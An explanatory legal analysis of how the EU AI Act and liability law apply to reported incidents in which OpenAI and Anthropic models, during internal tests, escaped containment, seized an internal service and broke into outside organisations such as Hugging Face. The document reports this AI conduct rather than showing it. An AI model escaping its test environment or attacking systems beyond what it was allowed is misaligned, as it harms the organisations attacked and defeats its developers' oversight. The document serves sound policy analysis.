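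It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had already received requests in August, but they probably had not. Virkkunen said at the time that the Commission had left out some providers with which it was in close dialogue, and in September Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both companies. He did not say whether either had received a formal request.

On the other hand, both companies clearly belong to the group that Virkkunen described to the Scientific Panel, the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The dates also suggest that they received an earlier request of some kind. The press reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from them, but the panel contributed its questions only after its meeting that day, so it is very unlikely that Virkkunen was referring to a request that already included those questions.

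The simplest explanation is that both companies had received general questions by 9 October, either in August or shortly before the interview, and that the AI Office sent the more detailed questions about the incidents afterwards. But Virkkunen may have been describing a request that her staff had not yet completed. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, which fits either version. The difference matters mainly for judging how quickly the Commission acted. If the first formal questions to the two companies went out in October, the Commission waited about two months after gaining the power to send them and relied on informal contact in the meantime.

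Informal talks can produce information faster than a formal procedure, particularly while a company is still finding out what happened, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the Commission was slow. Questions sent on the first possible day would have reached both companies before they had finished their own investigations. However, the Commission eventually decided that the information it had received voluntarily was not enough, and it turned to the formal procedure.

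### Requests that the press took for proceedings

Several October reports overstated the requests. Euronews wrote in its article summary that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word. Punto Informatico's headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission was opening an investigation. On 14 October the blogger aimo_admin (2026), in *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic*, shared an article from the German technology site Golem whose web address contains the phrase "official proceedings" in reference to the Hugging Face hack.

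No such proceedings existed in October. The Commission has to open them as a separate step, under an implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes what the regulation covers, including the opening and closing of proceedings, the company's access to the file, and its written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings.

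A company that receives a request has to answer questions but has no accusation to rebut. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the company could be fined for the conduct under investigation and gains the right to see and contest the case against it. The Commission can send requests even to companies that comply fully with the Act, and it sent a large number of them in August.

### The position in early December

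On 23 November the Scientific Panel met again, in person for the first time. The AI Office updated the members on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed how to begin the panel's work on loss of control, cyber risk and several other subjects. The European Commission announced no decision about OpenAI or Anthropic after the meeting.

On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg's Gian Volpicelli reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and that these could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, these people indicated that the case might concern a failure to assess risk during internal research. They thought the incidents could count as such a failure even though the Act exempts research activities.

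Such a case would rest on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which includes risks from a model's development. The Commission could then focus on what the companies did before and during the tests, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations after agents had taken control of an internal service. It would have to show that the risks mattered at EU level and overcome the objection that the Act does not apply to research, but it would not necessarily have to prove that the attacks caused serious harm in the EU.

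The Commission was more cautious in public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The statement corrects the October headlines but does not contradict Bloomberg's report, since the Commission could be preparing proceedings while it assesses the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

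## What the EU can do next, from further questions to a ban

The Commission can test a company's model, or ask the company to take it off the market, without opening formal proceedings. It needs them only to impose a fine. On 10 October 2026 ZDFheute, the news site of the German public broadcaster ZDF, reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that the Commission could in theory ban certain functions or whole models from the European market, for instance if the danger of hacking was too great. The article added that such steps were not under discussion in Brussels and that it was unclear how likely fines were. It also reported a warning that the rules do not specify who is liable when an AI agent attacks someone.

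The legal texts support most of this account, but the "ban" is normally a request to the company, backed by the threat of a fine. The article also bases its estimate of OpenAI's maximum fine on 2025 revenue, but the actual limit will probably depend on a different year's revenue.

### Testing a model with compulsory access

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information from its Article 91 requests is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. An unsatisfactory answer from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore justify an evaluation, even if the Commission had not found a breach. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but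 it does not need the Board's consent.

The Act mentions access through an API, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedural rules. The Commission can demand the model's weights (its trained parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, set a deadline, and specify how fast the connection must be. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the tests are and prepare its models for them.

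An evaluation on these terms would depend much less on the company's goodwill than METR's investigation at OpenAI did, where OpenAI chose the period that the researchers could examine. But Article 92 provides access to a model, and much of the evidence about the break-ins is in records of past test runs, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91. With both the records and the model, evaluators could check Anthropic's findings themselves by repeating the experiment in which it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger hints that the target was real.

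The Commission may have more trouble getting access to OpenAI's internal research model, which carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they come to market. That exclusion does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, either by picking members of the Scientific Panel directly or by recruiting others through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management or staff shared with the company, and any contracts with the company over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice, because some of the people who know most about these incidents have worked with the companies. METR, for example, has investigated one company's incident and signed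 an agreement to investigate the other's. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

The European Commission's statement *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, which reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. The Office expected to intensify the dialogues once its powers began.

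Under the Act, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting access to a model or asking the company to change its practices. Before a request for access, the dialogue can cover the company's internal testing of the model and its safeguards against systemic risk.

A structured dialogue can also end the matter. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce an EU-level risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

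Such a deal could appeal to both sides. OpenAI has already promised stricter isolation for high-risk tests and clearer rules for stopping them. If these promises became binding commitments, OpenAI could no longer quietly drop them whenever they slowed its research. In return, the company would avoid a finding that it had broken the law. The Commission would get safer tests sooner than it could through a contested fine.

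But a deal would leave open the main legal question, which is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If the Commission accepted commitments from both companies, no court would have to rule on it, and the next company to have such an incident could raise the same objection.

After settling with a company, the Commission can still reopen proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision to close the case was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk from the model changes significantly.

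### Orders to reduce a risk

Without a voluntary agreement, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. It may ask a company to comply with the basic duties in Article 53 or the rules in Article 54 on representatives of providers from outside the EU. It may also ask the company to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.

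The provision on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to the break-ins: risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. To make a company isolate its tests properly, the Commission would apparently first have to evaluate one of the company's models and find a serious concern. This is a roundabout way to fix a fault like Anthropic's, because checking the network connections in a test environment does not require evaluating the model.

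The Act's introductory recitals are less restrictive. The passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes requests for appropriate measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" in general. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a company could reasonably contest an order to comply with Article 55 if no evaluation had come first. The Commission could still fine the company, because it can fine a provider for infringing any relevant provision of the Act.

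### What a ban would involve

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal generally stops further supply, while a recall also applies to products that customers already have. A provider that runs a model on its own servers could do both by switching off access. Copies that users have downloaded would be much harder to recall.

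ZDFheute writes that the Commission can ban individual functions. The Act does not mention functions here, but a restriction could plausibly have that effect. Cornelißen also reads it this way, noting that certain versions or functions might be missing in the EU. He considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises businesses to plan for losing a model they depend on. One reason for the Commission to hesitate is that a ban would hurt these European customers as well as the company that made the mistake.

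As Article 93 is worded, the Commission needs less preparation to request a withdrawal than a safety fix. It must carry out an evaluation before asking a developer to reduce a risk, whereas a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". That condition is demanding in practice, because EU authorities must act proportionately and a court would want to know why a milder measure was not enough.

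A request for withdrawal also depends on the company to carry it out, and the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to do so. If a company refused for a long time, the obvious remedy would be a periodic penalty, which grows until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such penalties when it lists how to calculate the amount, but it sets no rate and expressly grants only a power to impose fines. A company might therefore argue that the Commission could fine it for refusing but not charge it by the day, though few companies with many European customers would want to test this.

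The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if a developer appears to have infringed the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The power to impose an interim ban appears in the implementing regulation but not in Article 92, 93 or 101 of the Act. The regulation cites Articles 92 and 101 as its legal basis, and these authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fines. A company that received an interim ban could argue that stopping sales of a model is a new power that only the EU's legislators can grant. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to rely on one of the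 listed grounds.

It would be hard to justify an emergency order over the summer's break-ins. They happened in July or earlier, both companies stopped the tests involved, and both have since announced changes. A new escape, or evidence that a company had resumed its tests without fixing the problem, would make urgency much easier to show.

A sales ban is also poorly suited to preventing accidents in testing. It would keep a model from European customers, but the company could keep testing it in the United States. OpenAI's internal research model was never on the market, so there is nothing to withdraw. The threat of a ban could still give a company a commercial reason to fix its tests. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or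 even bans.

### How the Commission would reach a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. In each case the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

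Negligence may be easier to prove than it seems, even though the software acted on its own. The Commission could point to OpenAI's decision to resume the evaluations despite earlier warnings, and to Anthropic's failure to check whether the test machines had an internet connection. It does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. It would be harder to show that these mistakes broke a duty in the Act.

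The implementing regulation sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It may already have used its powers to request information, evaluate a model or ask for measures.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company can then ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can normally see the rest without redactions, but may not pass it on to the company.
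4. The company replies in writing. It has at least 21 days and may use up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.
5. The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the proceedings.

The draft regulation gave companies less time to reply, as little as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Three weeks is still short for a dispute about how hundreds of agents behaved, although the Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request. Companies also have no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel, so OpenAI and Anthropic might not see the panel's advice even if it shaped any accusations against them.

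ZDFheute reports that the whole process usually takes months or years. This is consistent with the regulation, which sets minimum periods for the company but no deadline for the Commission to finish. The article also describes the more than 30 requests for information as a first step towards possible investigations. That makes fines sound closer than they were, because the Commission can send such requests without suspecting a breach. Fines have probably become more likely since the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc relayed in December.

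The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it ended. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten in total. If OpenAI's alleged failure ended in July 2026, the original deadline would be July 2031. A request in October 2026 about that failure would move the deadline to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. The period also pauses while the Court of Justice is reviewing a Commission decision.

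A more serious timing problem is that the break-ins happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation states whether the Commission can fine a company for breaches before that date, so both companies could argue that it cannot. The Commission would have a stronger case against a misleading answer to the October requests, or against a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company had not yet corrected.

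### How large a fine could be

Article 101 limits fines to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above that.

ZDFheute calculates a maximum fine of just under €400 million for OpenAI from its 2025 figures, which implies a turnover of about €13 billion. But Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year", which most naturally means the year before the Commission decides on the fine. A decision in 2027 would then be based on 2026 revenue, and a decision in 2028 on 2027 revenue. If a company is growing fast, the maximum fine therefore increases the longer the case takes.

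| Worldwide turnover in the year that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million |
| €13 billion (about the level implied for OpenAI in 2025) | €390 million |
| €26 billion (twice that level) | €780 million |
| €39 billion (three times that level) | €1.17 billion |

The same calculation applies to Anthropic, whose maximum fine rises by €30 million with each additional billion euros of turnover. For either company, the maximum equals about 11 days of revenue. That is a large sum for a company spending heavily on computing, but it would not threaten one that can raise billions from investors.

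The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, seriousness and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The company can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Who compensates the victims

None of these powers obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to compensate the organisations their models attacked. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, has pointed out that fines can punish a violation without giving the victim anything (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Act also offers consumers no direct route to claim damages from an AI developer, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its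 AI liability directive*.

Victims can still sue under ordinary national law. They would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused the damage, which can be difficult when an AI agent acted autonomously and the developer holds most of the evidence. The implementing regulation gives only the accused company and its advisers access to the Commission's file, so it does not help victims obtain that evidence.

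The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit, quoted by ZDFheute, warns that it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable for an attack by an AI agent. He expects the problem to get worse if nobody fixes it and more such incidents follow. Liability is simpler for the summer's break-ins because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, though there could still be a dispute over how much responsibility lies with Irregular, the company that supplied Anthropic's tests. Hugging Face and the other victims also have unusually good evidence because the developers have publicly described what their models did, which the developer may not do in the next case.

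#### The withdrawn directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a law for such cases, the AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault and causation in national courts. It was a fairly modest reform because it would have kept the requirement of fault. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* contrasts it with a more ambitious proposal from a study for the Parliament. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, and the study would not cap compensation or limit it to particular kinds of damage. But it proposed this only for high-risk AI systems, a category that does not automatically include a general-purpose model in a test.

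The directive had opponents in the Parliament as well as among governments. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that its internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October. Two months later the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

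#### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission defends the withdrawal by pointing to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it now expressly treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances must presume that a product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

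The directive would be of little use to victims like this summer's, even if it had already applied. Only individuals can claim under it, and the known victims are organisations. It covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not damage to data that a business uses for professional purposes. A manufacturer is also generally not liable for a product it never placed on the market, which would give OpenAI a defence for its research model. The directive would be more useful to a consumer who lost personal files because of a defective AI product on sale in the EU.

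#### The call for a new liability law

Four members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission for an AI liability law: Benifei, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara. ZDFheute quotes from their written question, which seeks to ensure that people and European companies are not left empty-handed. Voss and Benifei had made a similar request in an earlier letter, which proposed including an updated directive in the Commission's next package of digital reforms, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*.

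The break-ins have strengthened their argument, because the victims had no connection to the tests that harmed them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that the members see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection from large companies' experiments. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI explicitly, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026). Such a law would go further than reviving the old directive, and would matter most for a model that is not yet on sale.

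In the Parliament's debate on AI governance on 22 October, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. She also accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Her objection has some force against new safety rules, since nobody yet knows how well the existing ones work. It is weaker against a liability law, because even full enforcement of the AI Act would not compensate anyone. Her political group is also not united on the subject, since Voss, another member, called in the debate for liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

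Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He raised the idea after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web, which cites Politico.

The main obstacle is the member states. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the original directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments negotiate EU laws. He said the Commission saw no agreement in sight. The same governments would have to approve a new proposal. It would also probably come too late for Hugging Face and for Anthropic's victims, because new liability rules do not normally apply to damage that has already happened.

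## Whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing

The Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests without settling whether the AI Act covers those tests, but it must take a position on that question to fine either company over them. The Act excludes research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission reads this exclusion narrowly, and some lawyers think its reading goes further than the text supports.

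In April 2025, before the break-ins, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the law's relevance during development among the points that companies were struggling to interpret. Whether the Act covers escapes during testing will also matter to other developers. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that one of its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

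### The exclusion for research and testing

Two provisions contain the exclusion. Under Article 2(8), which covers activities, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that the July 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but not this paragraph.

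Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model and excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. The duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting fall on providers of general-purpose AI models. If OpenAI's research model does not legally count as one, those duties do not apply to it, regardless of the damage it did. Recital 97 supports this reading, because under it the duties begin once a model is on the market.

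Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, the law was not written with agents escaping during tests in mind. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

The Act's definitions support him on that last point. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies it for first use, to a customer or for its own use in the EU, for the system's intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and attacking Hugging Face was not their intended purpose. Placing a model on the market also means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which a company is unlikely to do by accident.

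Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. He told Soares that experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. He said the difficulty comes from the Act's origins as product legislation, which is built around the moment when a product enters the market.

Zhang Ying makes a related criticism in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Come to the Law's Attention", 2026). Zhang points out that developers usually upgrade an existing model rather than train an advanced one from scratch. An unreleased model can therefore be as capable as a finished product, and Zhang considers it a structural flaw that the duties depend on release.

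On Scannell's reading, such tests would still be subject to other EU law. Article 2(8) requires companies to conduct their research in accordance with applicable EU law, including the rules on personal data.

### The Commission's life-cycle reading

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the Act covers the entire life cycle of AI models, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The Commission had been more specific in September, telling Soares that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

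artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider's duties for a model that qualifies as general-purpose apply from the start of pre-training. The same company's later work on the model, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, belongs to the same life cycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says this work never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release.

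The Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55's duty to assess risks extends to a model's development, and a company may have to notify the Commission of a powerful model before finishing its training. These rules would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything that happened before release.

But a company could read "development" more narrowly, to mean updates to a model already on sale, or a fault that arises in training and harms people after release. On that reading, the company would have to examine how it had developed the model by the time of release, but the Act would not govern each test along the way.

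These two readings differ only modestly in practice for a model that goes on sale, because under both, the company must account for risks from development at some point. They differ much more for a model the company never sells.

#### Enforcement after an escape

According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official described a narrower policy to Euronews, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

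This is compatible with the life-cycle reading if it only describes the Commission's priorities, since the duties could apply throughout development while the Commission acted only on cases that caused harm outside the company. It is harder to defend as an interpretation of the law, because Article 2(8) excludes testing based on when it takes place and makes no exception for a test that has effects elsewhere. The Act refers to effects on the EU market when it defines systemic risk, but that definition concerns how serious a risk is, not when the Act applies to a model.

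The comparison with a virus also fits the life-cycle reading better, because laboratories have to follow containment rules before anything escapes, and an escape is often evidence that they broke them.

Gori raised a similar issue with Soares about product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that it did not want a product to leave its control. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach would be more useful in these cases, because neither company wanted its models to attack anyone.

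The official's argument also depends on an effect in the EU. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers there, but public accounts of the attack do not document this. In Anthropic's case, the victims are unnamed, and no one has publicly claimed an effect in the EU.

### Tests in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. At first sight, the tests fall under this exception, because the models attacked real organisations over the internet. The exception seems to fit Anthropic's tests particularly well, because its test machines were online from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment.

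However, the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* sets out the detailed rules, which are for high-risk systems. A company could use them, for example, to try recruitment software on real applicants before selling it. Anthropic, by contrast, thought it was running a simulation and had told its models so.

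Another limit makes the exception a weak basis for a case against either company. It applies to the exclusion in Article 2(8), but the definition in Article 3(63) has no similar exception. Even if a court accepted that Anthropic had tested its models in real-world conditions, a model still in development would not count as a general-purpose AI model or be subject to the duties for those models.

### Unreleased models that a company uses itself

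A company can use a model without selling it, for example to write software or help develop the next model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover such models. Andrš raises the question because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had worked through the legal argument seven months before the attack. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gets from internal use to the Act's duties in three steps:

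1. A model that a company has combined with tools and other software, as in an agent, is part of an AI system.
2. A company that makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU puts that system into service.
3. Under recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the rule in recital 97 a "legal fiction" and says it is regrettable that the Commission's guidelines quote it without explaining its limits.

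The second step is the weakest when applied to American companies, because the use has to take place in the EU. Pistillo suggests that it could be enough for employees in a European office to use the system or its output. OpenAI has disclosed that only a small number of its staff used the research model. The AI Office could ask where those staff worked, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as still excluding testing that a company does before it starts using a model internally. The argument would therefore work only if OpenAI was already using the research model when it ran the test.

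Recital 97 also exempts purely internal use if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Weil, another law firm, concludes that internal use is generally outside the Act unless one of these conditions fails. The Commission could argue that Claude Opus 4.7 affected people's rights when it downloaded user data in bulk, so the exemption does not cover it. But failing the recital's conditions does not by itself mean that the Act's duties apply. Anthropic could accept that its model had affected people's rights and still deny that it had placed the model on the market.

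#### The separate exclusion for science

OpenAI might also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), this one can still apply after the company has started using the model.

Pistillo considers the research exemption narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He compares this to a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, he would count training a small model to study how neural networks work as scientific research, and improving the methods used to train commercial models as product research. He concedes that size is an imperfect guide, since the particle physics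 laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale.

OpenAI's research model would be hard to fit within this exclusion. It was comparable in scale to a commercial model, OpenAI at first called it a "pre-release model", and the test conditions were evidently not under control. OpenAI would have a stronger argument under Articles 2(8) and 3(63), which do not require the research to be scientific.

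### How the arguments apply to each model

The strength of each argument depends largely on whether the model was already on the EU market when it attacked. In September the Commission declined to discuss which versions were available there, and the companies' public statements only partly answer the question.

| Model | On the EU market at the time? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably | OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as commercially available in August, without giving an EU release date |
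| OpenAI's research model | No | OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear | Anthropic refers to "production models" but runs these tests before release |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably not | Anthropic describes it as an early version |
| Anthropic's research model | No | Anthropic describes it as internal |

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The Commission's strongest case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web was calling it OpenAI's flagship about a week after OpenAI admitted the attack, so it had probably been on sale for at least a short time. If Sol was available in the EU by 11 July, when the attack began, the test did not take place before its release, so neither exclusion would apply. The Commission would not need its guidelines to show this. Scannell's argument would not help OpenAI here because it concerns models still in development.

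Removing a model's filters does not turn it into a different model, because filters are part of the software around it. OpenAI would therefore be unconvincing if it objected that it tested Sol without the filters customers get, and that this was not the product on sale.

A more serious difficulty for the Commission is that Sol played a smaller part in the attack. Under the argument that Bloomberg reported in December, the failure lies in how a company assessed risk during its internal research, so the Commission would not have to show that Sol did most of the damage. It could point out that OpenAI ran a model with its filters off on a network where agents had already escaped and seized control of an internal service. The case would rest on OpenAI's duty to assess Sol's risks, and the attack would be evidence that OpenAI had assessed them badly.

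*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the Hugging Face attack fell under the Act's duty to report incidents, but warns that future incidents may fall outside it.

#### OpenAI's research model

Scannell has the stronger argument about the research model. OpenAI had not released it, and both exclusions apply on their ordinary meaning. The Commission would need to show either that OpenAI had already put the model to use in the EU or that the model was legally the same as one on the market.

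The guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the Commission could argue that the research model was a version of Sol if both came from the same run. OpenAI has described the two as comparable in scale, but that does not establish whether they share a pre-training run. Zhang's point that developers usually build on existing models would support the Commission's argument.

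A court might well reject this argument. The guidelines seem meant to save companies from having to treat every update as a new model with its own paperwork. If they also meant that every experimental offshoot of a commercial model counted as being on the market, the exclusion in Article 3(63) would cover very little. The Commission would have a stronger case if it used the research model's behaviour only as evidence of how carefully OpenAI had managed a test that also involved Sol.

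#### The Claude models

Anthropic's legal position depends on dates it has not fully disclosed. If it tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 before releasing them, Scannell's reading would exclude the tests themselves from the Act. The Commission would then have to rely on the life-cycle reading, which is more persuasive for a model that later went on sale than for one that never did.

An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, after it had released newer models. Any risk assessment Anthropic made when it released Opus 4.6 therefore cannot have taken the break-in into account. The Commission could argue that a proper assessment would have included checking the records of the model's tests. This argument could be made even if the Act does not cover the January test, because it concerns what Anthropic knew, or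 should have known, when it put the model on the market.

Anthropic could reply that it had no reason to search for break-ins in what it believed was a closed simulation, and that even its first search of the records for them missed the January case. That would be a defence against a charge of negligence, not an argument that the Act does not apply.

The case that the Act covers Anthropic's internal research model is much weaker. The model broke into one company's application before stopping, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the model was on the market or that anyone in the EU used it.

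### Conduct before August 2026

Even if the Act covers a model, the Commission must also consider when the break-ins happened. All the known ones occurred in the year when, according to Tech Policy Press, the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet investigate or impose fines. The companies also stopped the tests before that year ended.

The gap does not prevent the Commission from investigating. EU courts generally apply new procedural rules as soon as they take effect, even to earlier events, so the Commission can send a request in October about a test in January. The Commission also clearly believes the duties were binding before it could enforce them. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May.

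However, the companies have the better argument against fines for conduct that ended in July. EU legislators made the duties apply from August 2025 but expressly postponed Article 101, the provision on fines for providers of general-purpose models, until August 2026. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, and the Court of Justice has applied the ban on retroactive penalties to fines in competition law. The Commission could respond that the companies had known since 2024 that the duties would bind them and that fines would follow, but the Act also ruled out fines under Article 101 before August 2026.

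The Commission therefore needs a breach that continued past 2 August. For OpenAI, this depends on whether the company had properly reassessed the risks of GPT-5.6 by then. It was still selling the model and had known for almost two weeks that Sol was involved in the attack. For Anthropic, it depends on whether the company had an adequate risk assessment for the models on sale when it had not yet found the January break-in. In both cases the Commission would be punishing the company for how it handled a released model in August, using the earlier tests as evidence.

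The guidelines could also help companies delay compliance. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If every later version counts as the same model, a company could argue that a 2026 version still gets the extra time because it descends from an older release. There is no public evidence that any of the models in these incidents descends from a release that old. But if the Commission treats two versions as one model to extend a company's duties, it cannot easily treat them as separate models to avoid delaying those duties.

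### What a court would have to decide

If a company challenged a fine, the dispute would go to the EU courts, and what the judges had to decide would depend on how broadly the Commission had framed its case. If the case covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to determine when OpenAI released the model in the EU, whether the duty to assess risks from development covers how a company runs its internal tests, and whether any breach lasted into August. They would not have to rule on unreleased models.

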